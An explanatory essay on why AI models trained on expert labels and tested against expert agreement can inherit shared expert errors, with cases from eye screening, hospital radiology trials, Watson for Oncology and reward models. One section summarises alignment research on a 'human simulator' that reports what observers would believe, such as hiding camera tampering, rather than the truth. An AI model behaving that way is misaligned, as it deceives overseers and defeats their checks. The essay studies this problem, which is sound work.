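# Circularity when AI trained on expert decisions is validated by expert agreement

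## How experts come to supply both the training labels and the test answers

Many AI systems learn a task from people's past decisions. A program that reads X-rays learns from radiologists' diagnoses, a program that marks essays learns from teachers' grades, and a chatbot learns in part from people's choices between two possible replies. Developers usually test such a system by comparing its answers with more decisions by the same sort of people, and they report that it is accurate if the match is close. But some of the mistakes experts make follow a pattern. A system can learn these mistakes, and a test that treats experts' decisions as the right answers will then count them as correct.

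### Training and testing on labelled cases

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph the backs of patients' eyes to catch this damage before they lose their sight. A trained grader looks at each photograph and records either "refer to a specialist" or "do not refer". That record is an expert label, a qualified person's judgement about one case, which a developer can use to train a model or to test one.

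Computer scientists call training on such labels supervised learning. The developer gathers thousands of photographs, each with its label. The model begins as a large formula with arbitrary settings. It takes in the pixels of one photograph and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the developer reads as the probability that the label is "refer". The training procedure compares that number with the label and adjusts the settings slightly so that the output would be closer to the label next time. It repeats this many times across the whole collection.

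Training shrinks the gap between the model's output and the label, so the model, strictly, learns to predict what a grader would write down, not the condition of the eye itself. In *The problem with the ‘truth’*, Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same thing for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows outside it. An expert radiologist labels the MRI scans, and the trained model may replicate that radiologist's opinion in every instance. They add that if the labeller makes an error, so will the tool. That is too strong for occasional errors, since random ones tend to average out over thousands of cases, but it is about right for mistakes that graders share on the same kind of photograph.

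A developer cannot judge a model on the photographs it trained on, because a model with enough settings can memorise them. The developer therefore sets aside some labelled photographs beforehand as a held-out test set. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) interviewed 15 researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands who build medical AI. Some keep a separate dataset for testing, while others split one labelled dataset, using the larger part for training and smaller parts for validation and testing. Researchers treat it as a serious fault if test cases leak into the training set. Holding photographs out ensures that they are new to the model, but in a split dataset the same graders still supply both the training and test labels.

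The reference standard is whatever the tester takes as the right answer. Developers often call it "ground truth", a phrase borrowed from fields such as meteorology, where it refers to conditions that someone has observed and measured. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, prefer "reference standard" because, they argue, absolute truth is not available in practice. The 2024 update of CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, made the same switch, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, still used both terms in its draft guidance of January 2025, writing "clinical reference standard (ground truth)".

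A reference standard can come from something other than an expert's reading of the image. A 2020 primer, *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, lists tissue under the microscope (histopathology), follow-up examinations, a different type of scan, and clinical outcomes such as the time until a tumour returns. For the retinal photograph, it could be the findings of an eye doctor who widened the pupil and examined the eye directly. Such evidence costs more to collect, and for most stored images nobody collected it. An expert can label any stored image, but the work can be slow. One of Högberg's interviewees described neurologists painting the regions of a brain by hand onto slice after slice of a scan, which could take a full working day for a single brain.

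### Accuracy, AUC and kappa

Developers usually report how well a model matches the labels as an agreement score. The simplest is accuracy against labels, the share of test cases on which the model's answer equals the label. It makes models look better than they are when the condition is rare. If graders marked 10 photographs in 100 "refer", a model that never refers anyone scores 90%.

The model returns a number rather than a verdict, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which a patient is referred. A low threshold catches more of the photographs labelled "refer" but also flags more of the others. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids depending on any one threshold. The curve plots the share of "refer" photographs caught against the share of "do not refer" photographs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. Equivalently, the AUC is the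 probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen photograph labelled "refer" than to a randomly chosen one labelled "do not refer", with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 means that the model perfectly separates the two groups defined by the labels.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers, or between a model and a reader, after allowing for the agreement they would reach by luck:

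κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 10 of 100 photographs "refer", and they agree on 90 of the 100. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "refer" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the photographs and "do not refer" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This low figure is fair because both graders flagged only 5 of the 15 photographs that at least one of them flagged. Most of their 90% agreement comes from healthy eyes that were easy to grade.

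None of these formulas has a term for the patient's actual condition. Each compares one set of answers with another, so its value depends on whose answers the tester chose. *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) found that the best model for sorting written accounts of road crashes into categories changed with the source of the labels. Models that scored higher against the dataset's own labels tended to agree less with human experts. Several of the specialised models gave the same answers as one another 96 to 98% of the time but agreed much less with the experts, and one of them reached a kappa of only 0.026 with one expert, barely above chance. General-purpose language models agreed more with the experts, with a kappa of up to 0.81.

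### Raters' choices between two answers

There is usually no single right answer for a chatbot to give, so developers collect comparisons. A rater reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a question and one answer and returns a score. During training, an S-shaped function converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that the rater picked each one. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring answer about 88%. The training procedure adjusts the model's settings to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The finished reward model can then replace the raters, scoring millions of answers while the developer trains the chatbot to produce ones that score well. The developer tests the reward model on comparisons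 held out from training by computing pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater picked. Raters' choices therefore serve as both training labels and test answers, as the grader's "refer" does.

Developers also use language models as judges, instructing one model to grade another's output against a list of criteria. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, describes judges whose criteria start from human experts' annotations and whose verdicts developers then validate against human experts' annotations. The paper warns that if the annotators are inconsistent, the validation is unreliable however well the judge is designed. It recommends a procedure for getting annotators to agree more, which addresses inconsistency but would not catch a mistake on which all the annotators already agree.

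### One source on both sides of the comparison

The validation is circular because the training labels and the test labels come from the same source, so an error in that source appears in both. For example, graders may tend to overlook a certain kind of swelling because it hardly shows in a flat photograph. Eyes with that swelling are then labeled "do not refer" in both the training and test sets. A model that learns to give this answer is marked correct, while a model that detected the swelling and recommended referral would be marked wrong.

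A cruder kind of circularity occurs when the model itself helps to set the test answers. A 2025 commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticised a study of commercial software for reading X-rays of cats and dogs. The study had classed each finding as normal or abnormal by the majority opinion of the participating radiologists and the software, so the software helped to decide whether its own answers were correct. Ordinarily, only the experts who taught the model set the test answers. That circularity is harder to notice, because having experts grade a machine looks like the outside check one would want.

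Two sets of labels can share a source to different degrees. The same grader may have labelled both. More often, different people labelled them but trained from the same manual and looked at the same sort of image, so they are liable to miss the same things. Drukker and colleagues ask whether models are learning "the 'truth' or modeling annotators", and they recommend that, where possible, different people label the training and test cases to avoid what they call self-consistency bias. This removes the quirks of individual labellers but not blind spots shared by the whole profession.

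The labels can also come from records of past decisions, without anyone labeling cases for the model. Another of their examples is a model that predicts which patients will go to intensive care, trained and validated on a hospital's record of which patients it admitted. If the hospital's admissions were biased, the bias is in both the training and test data, and the model can reproduce it and still score well.

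The developers in Högberg's study know about this problem. One of them, whose work includes heart signals, said that ground truth in the field has long been whatever the doctor said about the image, and that the machine cannot be better than the doctor as long as this is true. He said that developers have to train on something better, "because otherwise you learn to do the same mistakes we had before".

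### How often experts' readings serve as the test answers

Retinal photographs are a good example because regulators have approved many devices that read them. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, identified 36 AI products for analysing eye images with approval in Europe, Australia or the United States, and 131 published studies of how well they work. Those studies used 167 datasets to measure diagnostic accuracy. The reference standard usually came from human graders looking at the same image the device received. A small subset used the findings of a routine clinical examination, a fuller set of photographs of the same eye, or both.

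One grader labelled the images in 29 of the 167 datasets, two graders in 43, and three or more in 41. For the remaining 54, about a third, the studies did not specify the number. Studies resolved disagreements between graders by discussion, by majority or by calling in a senior colleague. Some studies with a single grader rechecked only the cases where the grader and the device disagreed. This can correct the grader when the device was right, but it leaves any errors they share unreviewed.

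Ong and colleagues counted only how test sets were labelled and did not trace where each device's training labels came from. Those labels probably come from graders too in most cases, since supervised learning needs many labels and graders are the obvious source. A 2024 review of AI for guiding anaesthetists' ultrasound scans, *Artificial intelligence for ultrasound scanning in regional anaesthesia*, treats the ground truth used to train a model and the ground truth used to test it as the same thing. In the publications it covered, ground truth was human interpretation of the images by between one and 15 people, though many did not report the number.

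Cancer imaging is better off because pathologists often examine suspected tumours. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, a 2021 survey, found that half of its 186 studies used a definitive clinical standard, mostly histopathology. It is therefore common, but not universal, for experts to supply both the training labels and the test answers, and how common it is depends on whether the field has a better standard available. The FDA's draft guidance would make this overlap easier to spot, since it recommends that manufacturers describe the criteria and expertise behind the reference standard for both the development data and the validation data.

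### Five imaging tools at one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes what happens when a buyer starts to ask where the labels came from. The researchers spent eleven months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside, while it decided whether to adopt five AI tools. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings, conducted 22 interviews and followed 23 managers, most of whom were also practising radiologists.

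The managers began with the AUC. Radiologists learn to judge new imaging equipment by its AUC, as they did long before AI, so they took a high value from a published study seriously. All five tools had impressive AUCs.

| Tool | Reported score | Labels behind the reported score | Labels in the hospital's own trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlining (MRI) | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
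| Bone age (child's hand X-ray) | 0.989 for matching experts within 12 months | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two senior radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90–0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammogram reading | 0.93, which is 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
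| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | Mostly one radiologist's reading |

Next the managers asked about the credentials of the people who had produced the labels. They did not yet doubt that labels from good enough experts would be true. One manager, looking at the bone age tool, said she would trust it more if the labels came from paediatric radiologists who had read thousands of such X-rays than if they came from college students.

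Then the hospital ran its own trials. For each tool, the managers picked experts from their own department, had them label a set of local cases, and measured how well the tool's output matched those labels. For the two breast tools, they added pathology results or a three-month follow-up where these existed. The managers were already deciding what counted as the right answer. For the chest tool, they moved an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because they did not want it to push cases up the urgent list.

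None of the five tools met expectations, and the results were far worse than the published scores had suggested. One brain tumour outline, which a manager called "atrocious", included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

To find the reason, the managers compared how the tools reached an answer with how they did. Radiologists estimate bone age by matching the X-ray to a printed atlas, and hospitals use different atlases, so the bone-age tool might have learned a standard that Urbanside did not follow. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and did not use the patient's history. In the mammography study, the radiologists read each case without the patient's earlier images to keep the comparison with the machine fair, although skipping those images in a clinic would count as malpractice.

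The managers then turned to their own labels. They put one of the hospital's tumour outlines on the screen, found patchy areas in it, and debated at length how each of them would have drawn it. The manager in charge of the bone age trial realised that she did not know how closely her colleagues agreed with one another, or even with themselves on a second reading. The radiologist's reading was the only standard they had, and another manager said of it, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" Lebovitz and colleagues cite research estimating that diagnostic errors occur in 10 to 20 percent of radiology cases.

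The trials show how much a high score depends on whose labels it is measured against. The bone age tool had matched one group of specialists almost perfectly, then often disagreed with another group with the same qualifications. The trials do not show that the tools learned errors from the experts who labelled their training data. A tool can do badly at a new hospital because the scanners or the patients differ, and when a tool and a local expert disagreed, nothing in the trials established which was wrong. The two breast tools also do not fit the pattern on the developers' side, because their published scores rested largely on biopsies and follow-up. The hospital tested them mainly against a single radiologist's opinion.

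Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is knowledge that can be written down as an output, such as "malignant" or "nine years and four months". Know-how is the practised skill experts use to reach an output they are willing to act on when the evidence is uncertain. A radiologist, for example, pulls up last year's scan, reads the notes, telephones a colleague or orders another test. Labels record only know-what, and an AUC captures only know-what because it compares one set of outputs with another. This matters for the circularity because a label can be worse than the expert who gave it. A good radiologist who has to judge one image, with no history and nobody to ask, will make mistakes that she would have caught at work, and those mistakes go into the dataset.

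Three of the five tools moved forward. The managers kept the bone age and brain tumour tools because the existing methods were so poor that, as one manager said of measuring tumours, "almost anything would be an improvement". They kept the chest tool because it only reordered the queue, and a radiologist would still read every case. The two breast tools remained in doubt. The profession does have a better standard for breast cancer, pathology or long-term follow-up, and the managers knew they had not used it for most of their cases.

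## Why agreement with experts is weak evidence of correctness

When a tool and a local radiologist disagreed at Urbanside, nobody could establish which was wrong. Both can also be wrong when they agree, but the mistake is easier to overlook because people seldom check readings that match. This problem arises wherever an expert can be wrong about a fact, such as whether a retina is swollen. Some expert judgements don't depend on such a fact, and they raise different questions.

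### The argument, premise by premise

The argument against relying on agreement has three premises:

1. Training fits the model to predict expert labels, whether or not they are correct.
2. Some expert errors are predictable from the case, like the faint swelling that graders tend to overlook.
3. The test labels contain the same predictable errors, because they come from the same experts or from others who make the same mistakes.

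Suppose a copying model predicts what experts would say, including their mistakes, while a truth-tracking model gives the correct answer even where experts are wrong. Experts are right about most cases, so both models match the expert labels on those cases and get high scores. The models differ on shared errors, which are mistakes that experts tend to make together on the same kind of case. There, only the copying model matches the labels, so it scores higher than the truth-tracking model.

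Let *s* be the share of test cases with a shared error, and *r* the share where the label is wrong for a passing reason, such as a tired grader. The copying model disagrees with the labels on about *r* of the cases, and the truth-tracking model on about *r* + *s*. If *s* is 3%, the truth-tracking model scores about three points lower because it gets that 3% right. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the highest scorer therefore selects slightly for the shared error.

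The argument depends most on the second premise. If experts' mistakes were all random, the best prediction of what a grader would write would usually be the right answer, and the two imaginary models would be nearly the same. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that assumes experts are probably right where they consistently give one answer. It uses records from a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The model learns from the workers' decisions on the kinds of case they judge consistently. For other cases, it learns from whether the authorities later removed the child from the home. The paper acknowledges that consistency can also come from shared mistaken beliefs or biases, and that the recorded data alone cannot rule this out.

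Overall error rates are not enough to determine *s* either, because they combine individual readers' mistakes with blind spots that most readers have. Researchers have to measure *s* separately in each field, and usually nobody has.

### What a high score is evidence for

A result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier under the first than under the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

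odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score | truth-tracking) / P(score | copying)

Here P(score | truth-tracking) is the probability of such a score if the model is truth-tracking, and P(score | copying) is the probability if it is copying. Suppose a developer initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, and the model then matches 95% of the labels. If shared errors are rare, both kinds of model would score about that well, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds stay close to even.

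If experts often make the same errors, a model that tracks the truth is unlikely to reach 95% agreement with them. A model that copies experts is then more likely to reach that score, so the score is evidence of copying. If one label in ten in a test set is wrong, a model that matches every label is wrong on one case in ten.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

In section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone making this mistake by buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed is true. The copies all came off the same press, so they would match whether the report was true or false, and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1.

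Wittgenstein's newspaper example comes from a discussion of whether a person could give words a meaning that nobody else could understand even in principle. In the same passage, he imagines someone looking up a word in a table that exists only in the imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that readers often take the passage to be about unreliable memory, when the question is whether there was ever anything definite to remember. The remark that applies to testing a model comes shortly before the newspaper example, and is quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*: "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

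New labels from the same graders can expose slips in individual labels. Each grader also looks at the photograph again, so the new label depends partly on the eye itself. But it also depends on habits the graders share, and where those habits decide the answer, a second label adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI systems safe, studied the same problem in a different setting. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what a sequence of actions will lead to and forecasts what the security camera will show. Some sequences keep thieves out, but others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the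 picture looks fine although the diamond is gone. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally.

To get that information, the engineers train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal workings and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They choose simple situations in which people can tell what happened, and train the reporter to give the same answers people give. Two very different reporters would get identical scores in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match as long as the people are right. If the system tampers with the camera in a way that no person could spot, the direct translator answers that the diamond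 is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake in the people's answers favours the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the human simulator reproduces the mistake. They are more troubled that the two fit the labels equally well even when the labels are perfect. For flawed labels they see several promising remedies, such as training another AI system to point out to the labellers how they might be wrong, or finding the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour and rechecking them. They also argue that a training method that already favoured the direct translator would tolerate some small number of bad labels. A little shared error therefore need not produce a model that copies people's answers, though it always pushes training in that direction.

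ARC later held a prize competition for ways of training the direct translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that a human simulator leaves out much of what the predictor has computed. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among things a person might believe. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

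The direct translator is a truth-tracking model and the human simulator is a copying model. The vault is an easier case than medicine in one respect, because the predictor already contains the correct answer. A retinal model starts with pixels and labels, and may never have learned to detect the faint swelling. Even if it has, training on those labels still pushes its answer towards "do not refer".

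### Overfitting, leakage and other kinds of circularity

Several better-known faults can also make a test score too high, and their remedies do not cure this one.

A held-out test set exposes overfitting because an overfitted model does worse on new cases. An inherited error (a shared error the model learned from its labels) doesn't lower the model's score on new cases, because the experts make the same error there.

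Leakage can occur even when no photograph is in both sets, for example when a patient's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), recommends keeping all of a patient's data on one side of the split and testing on cases from a later period and from other hospitals. These precautions change which patients are in the test but not the graders' habits, except that graders at another hospital may have different habits.

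Medical researchers usually call it incorporation bias when the tool being tested helps set the reference standard. The veterinary X-ray study that counted the software's own vote is an example, and the commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* calls this "a form of circular logic". On average, fewer than six radiologists read each of the 50 cases, so the software supplied more than a seventh of the votes. The study also sorted findings into clear and ambiguous ones by how much the readers, including the software, disagreed, so the software helped decide which findings counted as ambiguous as well as what the correct answers were. The researchers could easily fix this by dropping the software's vote and recalculating. However, if the software had learned from radiologists with the same blind spots as those in the study, it would still score higher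 for copying their mistakes.

The philosopher William Alston described a deeper problem, which he called epistemic circularity. Someone who wants to show that eyesight is reliable can list occasions when it was right, but needs eyesight or another sense to know what the right answers were. The argument is circular because the person must rely on eyesight to accept its premises, even though none of them states that eyesight is reliable. Alston doubted that anyone can avoid this for the most basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory.

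A developer reasons in a similar circle when defending the reliability of a panel of radiologists by pointing out that other radiologists agree with them. But reading a scan is not a basic source of belief in Alston's sense. A tester willing to pay for a biopsy can often avoid the circularity, because a biopsy can check the reading without relying on another radiologist's opinion of the image.

### Watson for Oncology

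Agreement with experts was the main evidence for IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients and went on sale in the mid-2010s. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* reports that the software held text from more than 300 medical journals and textbooks, the hospital's own treatment guideline, and literature that its experts had selected by hand. A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, carried by KQED, found that the software's recommendations were based "exclusively on training by human overseers".

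Watson for Oncology sorted each patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals then measured concordance, the share of patients for whom the program's advice matched that of a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), came from the Manipal cancer centre in Bangalore, and several of its researchers worked for IBM. It compared the program's advice with the board's on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% concordance.

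Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, took that figure apart. The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, and the program gave its advice in 2016, by which time some treatments had changed. The researchers therefore asked the board to look again, without seeing the program's advice, but only at the cases where the two had disagreed. Some of the original matches might have turned into disagreements on a second look, and nobody looked. Concordance could only stay the same or rise, and it rose from 73% to 93%. (Some of the eye-device studies had the same flaw.)

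Both figures also include cases where the board's choice appeared anywhere on the "for consideration" list, whose length the paper did not give. In the first comparison, the program recommended the board's choice, rather than only listing it for consideration, in 46% of cases.

The same pattern appeared in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), which pooled nine studies from India, China and South Korea. Concordance was 81.5% with the "for consideration" list and 52.7% without it.

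IBM offered such numbers as evidence for the product. A post on IBM's Watson Health blog cited the Manipal results for other cancers to show how often the program and doctors around the world come to the same conclusion. Agreement was 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal and 81% for colon. The practice of presenting agreement as evidence continued after IBM's marketing ended. A 2023 review, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, tabulates concordance with tumour boards, although its title refers to accuracy.

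The case fits the first premise well because the program learned to recommend what a group of New York specialists would recommend. It fits the third premise only loosely because the boards that tested the program, in Bangalore and other Asian cities, had not taught it. The boards had presumably read many of the same trials and guidelines as the New York doctors, so they may have shared some of the doctors' errors, but none of these studies measured how many.

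Disagreement was also hard to interpret. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* notes that differences in Thailand often came from regional guidelines, and that cost was the main reason for disagreement in one Chinese review. If a board rejects a drug because the patient cannot afford it, the board has not made an error, and the program that listed the drug may not have either. Doctors outside the United States complained to STAT that the advice was biased towards American patients and methods of care. Concordance therefore largely measured how closely local practice resembled practice at one hospital in New York.

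None of this shows which advice was better for patients. The Manipal study's lead author told Targeted Oncology that the study was not designed to judge that. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that, as of September 2017, IBM had published no papers on how the program affected doctors and patients. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) later examined how concordance related to prognosis in stomach cancer.

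In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's own medical specialists and customers had identified (report reproduced in the AI Incident Database). The slides attributed these largely to training on a small number of invented patients and the expertise of a few specialists for each type of cancer. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the bad advice arose while IBM was testing the system and never reached real patients. Morris (2018) also reported that no patients were harmed, and that IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date.

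The slides do not show that the program inherited its teachers' mistakes, although people sometimes cite this episode as proof that it did. Doctors recognised the advice as unsafe when they read it, so these were not errors that the whole profession shares. The episode does illustrate how much an average can leave out. In the studies that gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 patients, Zhou and colleagues found that the program had marked the board's choice "not recommended" in almost 10% of cases. A concordance rate does not show whether those disagreements were harmless differences in local custom or involved dangerous advice from the program or the board.

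More data does not remove a preference that all the experts labeling it share, because their labels for the extra cases reflect that preference too. Yet in response to concerns about learning from one hospital, the head of IBM's Watson Health division said, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have," as quoted by Science-Based Medicine.

### Where agreement is good evidence

Agreement with experts can still rule out gross failure. A model that has learned nothing useful, or that breaks on images from a new scanner, would almost never match 95% of the expert labels in a test set with a fair mix of answers. By Bayes' rule, a score that high is therefore strong evidence against both failures. At Urbanside, one neuroradiologist's outlines were enough to expose the brain tumour tool's worst mistakes. For a first check on a new system, expert labels are cheap and usually good enough.

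Agreement is also good evidence where someone has already established by other means how reliable the experts are. Suppose earlier studies compared radiologists' readings with biopsies and found them right in 90% of cases, and a model now matches the radiologists' labels on 95% of similar cases. At worst, the radiologists were right in every case where the model disagrees with them, so the model makes their 10% of errors plus another 5% and is right 85% of the time. At best, each disagreement corrects one of their errors, and the model is right 95% of the time. As agreement rises towards 100%, this range narrows to the experts' own 90%. So agreement can show that a model is about as good as experts of known quality, which is often all that a hospital needs, but it cannot show that the model is better. The calculation also assumes that the test labels are as good as the readings in the earlier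 studies, and a radiologist who labels a single image with no patient history may not reach 90%.

Someone could also object to the first premise, because training on flawed labels does not guarantee a flawed model. If faint swelling is rare in the training set and obvious swelling is common, a model may learn that swelling means "refer" and flag the faint cases too, against their labels. That would be welcome, but the agreement score would count each such case as a mistake, so a tester who looked only at the score would never find out. The cases where model and labels disagree are worth sending for an outside check, along with a sample of the cases where they agree. The Manipal researchers did not include such a sample.

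The most common reply to the third premise is that different groups of experts can label the training and test cases. This helps only to the extent that the two groups make different errors. If both groups learned the same mistake from a common source, a model that repeats it will still agree with the test labels.

Agreement with experts can be much weaker evidence of correctness when the experts testing a model make the same errors as the experts whose decisions trained it. Suppose that each group is wrong on 10% of cases in a yes-or-no diagnosis, and that the model has learned to answer exactly as the first group does. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the model and the testing experts are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%. They agree on 82% of cases, and about one in eighty of those matching answers is wrong. If the two groups make the same errors, the model and the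 testing experts agree on every case, but one in ten matching answers is wrong. The agreement score is higher even though a matching answer is less likely to be correct. A very high score could also mean that both groups are rarely wrong. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester has to find out what was actually the matter with at least some of the patients.

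## When expert judgement defines the right answer and when it only reports it

A diagnosis is a claim about the patient's body, so finding out what was wrong with the patient settles who was right. Some questions may have no comparable fact behind them. If every competent judge finds a joke funny, it is hard to say what would make them all mistaken. Where experts cannot be wrong together, they have no shared errors for a model to learn, and a model that predicts their answers is doing what it should. A developer could defend a reward model trained on raters' choices this way, by claiming that the raters' preferences are the right answers.

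### A test from Plato

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In the first case, the gods are recognising something that was already there, and in principle they could have missed it. In the second, their love makes it pious, so they cannot be mistaken.

An expert label may be correct because it matches a fact that doesn't depend on the experts' judgement, or because their judgement makes it correct. A practical way to decide which is to ask whether any possible finding could show that all the experts were wrong. If so, their judgement only reports the right answer. If not, it may define it.

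Even when judgement defines the right answer, not every judgement counts. An object is red, roughly, if it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight, so someone who sees it under a yellow street lamp can still get its colour wrong. The philosopher Crispin Wright, who discusses the contrast between defining and reporting the right answer in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), requires a description of the right judges and conditions that doesn't mention the right answer. Otherwise the claim that their judgement defines the answer is empty, since anybody is infallible under "whatever conditions make them right".

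### From a broken bone to a joke

Suppose a radiologist sees no fracture on an X-ray of an injured wrist, but a CT scan a week later shows that the original injury broke a bone. The bone would have been broken even if ten radiologists had agreed that it was not, so their judgement only reports the right answer.

Expert judgement both defines and reports the severity of diabetic eye damage. Graders commonly use five grades, from no damage to the growth of fragile new blood vessels. Specialists chose the boundaries between grades rather than discovering them in the eye. Each grader then reports which grade's definition an eye meets, and can get it wrong. For example, an eye can qualify as "severe" by having more than 20 small bleeds in each quarter of the retina, and a grader can miscount them.

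*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives expert judgement a larger role in defining the right answer. Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, partly by the share of plasma cells (a type of immune cell) in the bone marrow. Experienced haematologists disagree about which borderline cells to count. Gitau argues that neither side is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a standard that nobody has fully written down. On this view, a diagnosis is correct if it fits a professional standard, not if it matches a reality independent of that standard.

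That is plausible for the name of a borderline cell, but less convincing for the patient, because whether the disease damages the bones and kidneys does not depend on what anyone calls the cells. Gitau also warns that a model with 94% accuracy does not necessarily match clinical reality 94% of the time, which assumes there is a clinical reality to match.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing instruments, categories and labellers. In one of their examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers regrouped the same pixels into five broader types, a new model reached 92%. The right set of categories depends on which differences matter for landing a rover.

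Another of their examples shows the limit of that freedom. A popular dataset for training models labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and did not record which ones. People chose the two categories, but their choice did not make any mushroom poisonous. If a model called one of the unknown mushrooms edible, the test would count that as an error whether or not the mushroom was safe.

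Whether a chatbot's answer is helpful depends partly on facts. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug is unhelpful even if a rater liked it. If the only issue is whether an answer is too long or too blunt, the reaction of the person who asked may be the only basis for judging it. With a joke, a person's judgement comes even closer to defining the right answer, though a judge can still fail by missing the pun or by having heard the joke the day before.

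### Early cancer on a slide

*Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019) argues that pathologists' labels are no gold standard for early cancer, even though a biopsy lets pathologists examine the tissue itself instead of relying on a radiologist's reading. The word "cancer" has two meanings in this argument. Patients and their doctors care about a process in which an untreated tumour causes symptoms and eventually kills. A pathologist sees one moment of that process and defines cancer by the look of the cells, the structure of the surrounding tissue and chemical markers. Healthcare IT News quotes Adamson and Welch as saying "there is no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer.

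*Cancer overdiagnosis* (Srivastava, Koay and colleagues, 2019) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. The pathologist has applied the criteria for cancer correctly, but the tumour would never have harmed the patient. Overdiagnosis is therefore different from a misdiagnosis and from a false positive, in which a test flags someone who does not have cancer. The harm comes from surgery, radiation or chemotherapy that the patient did not need.

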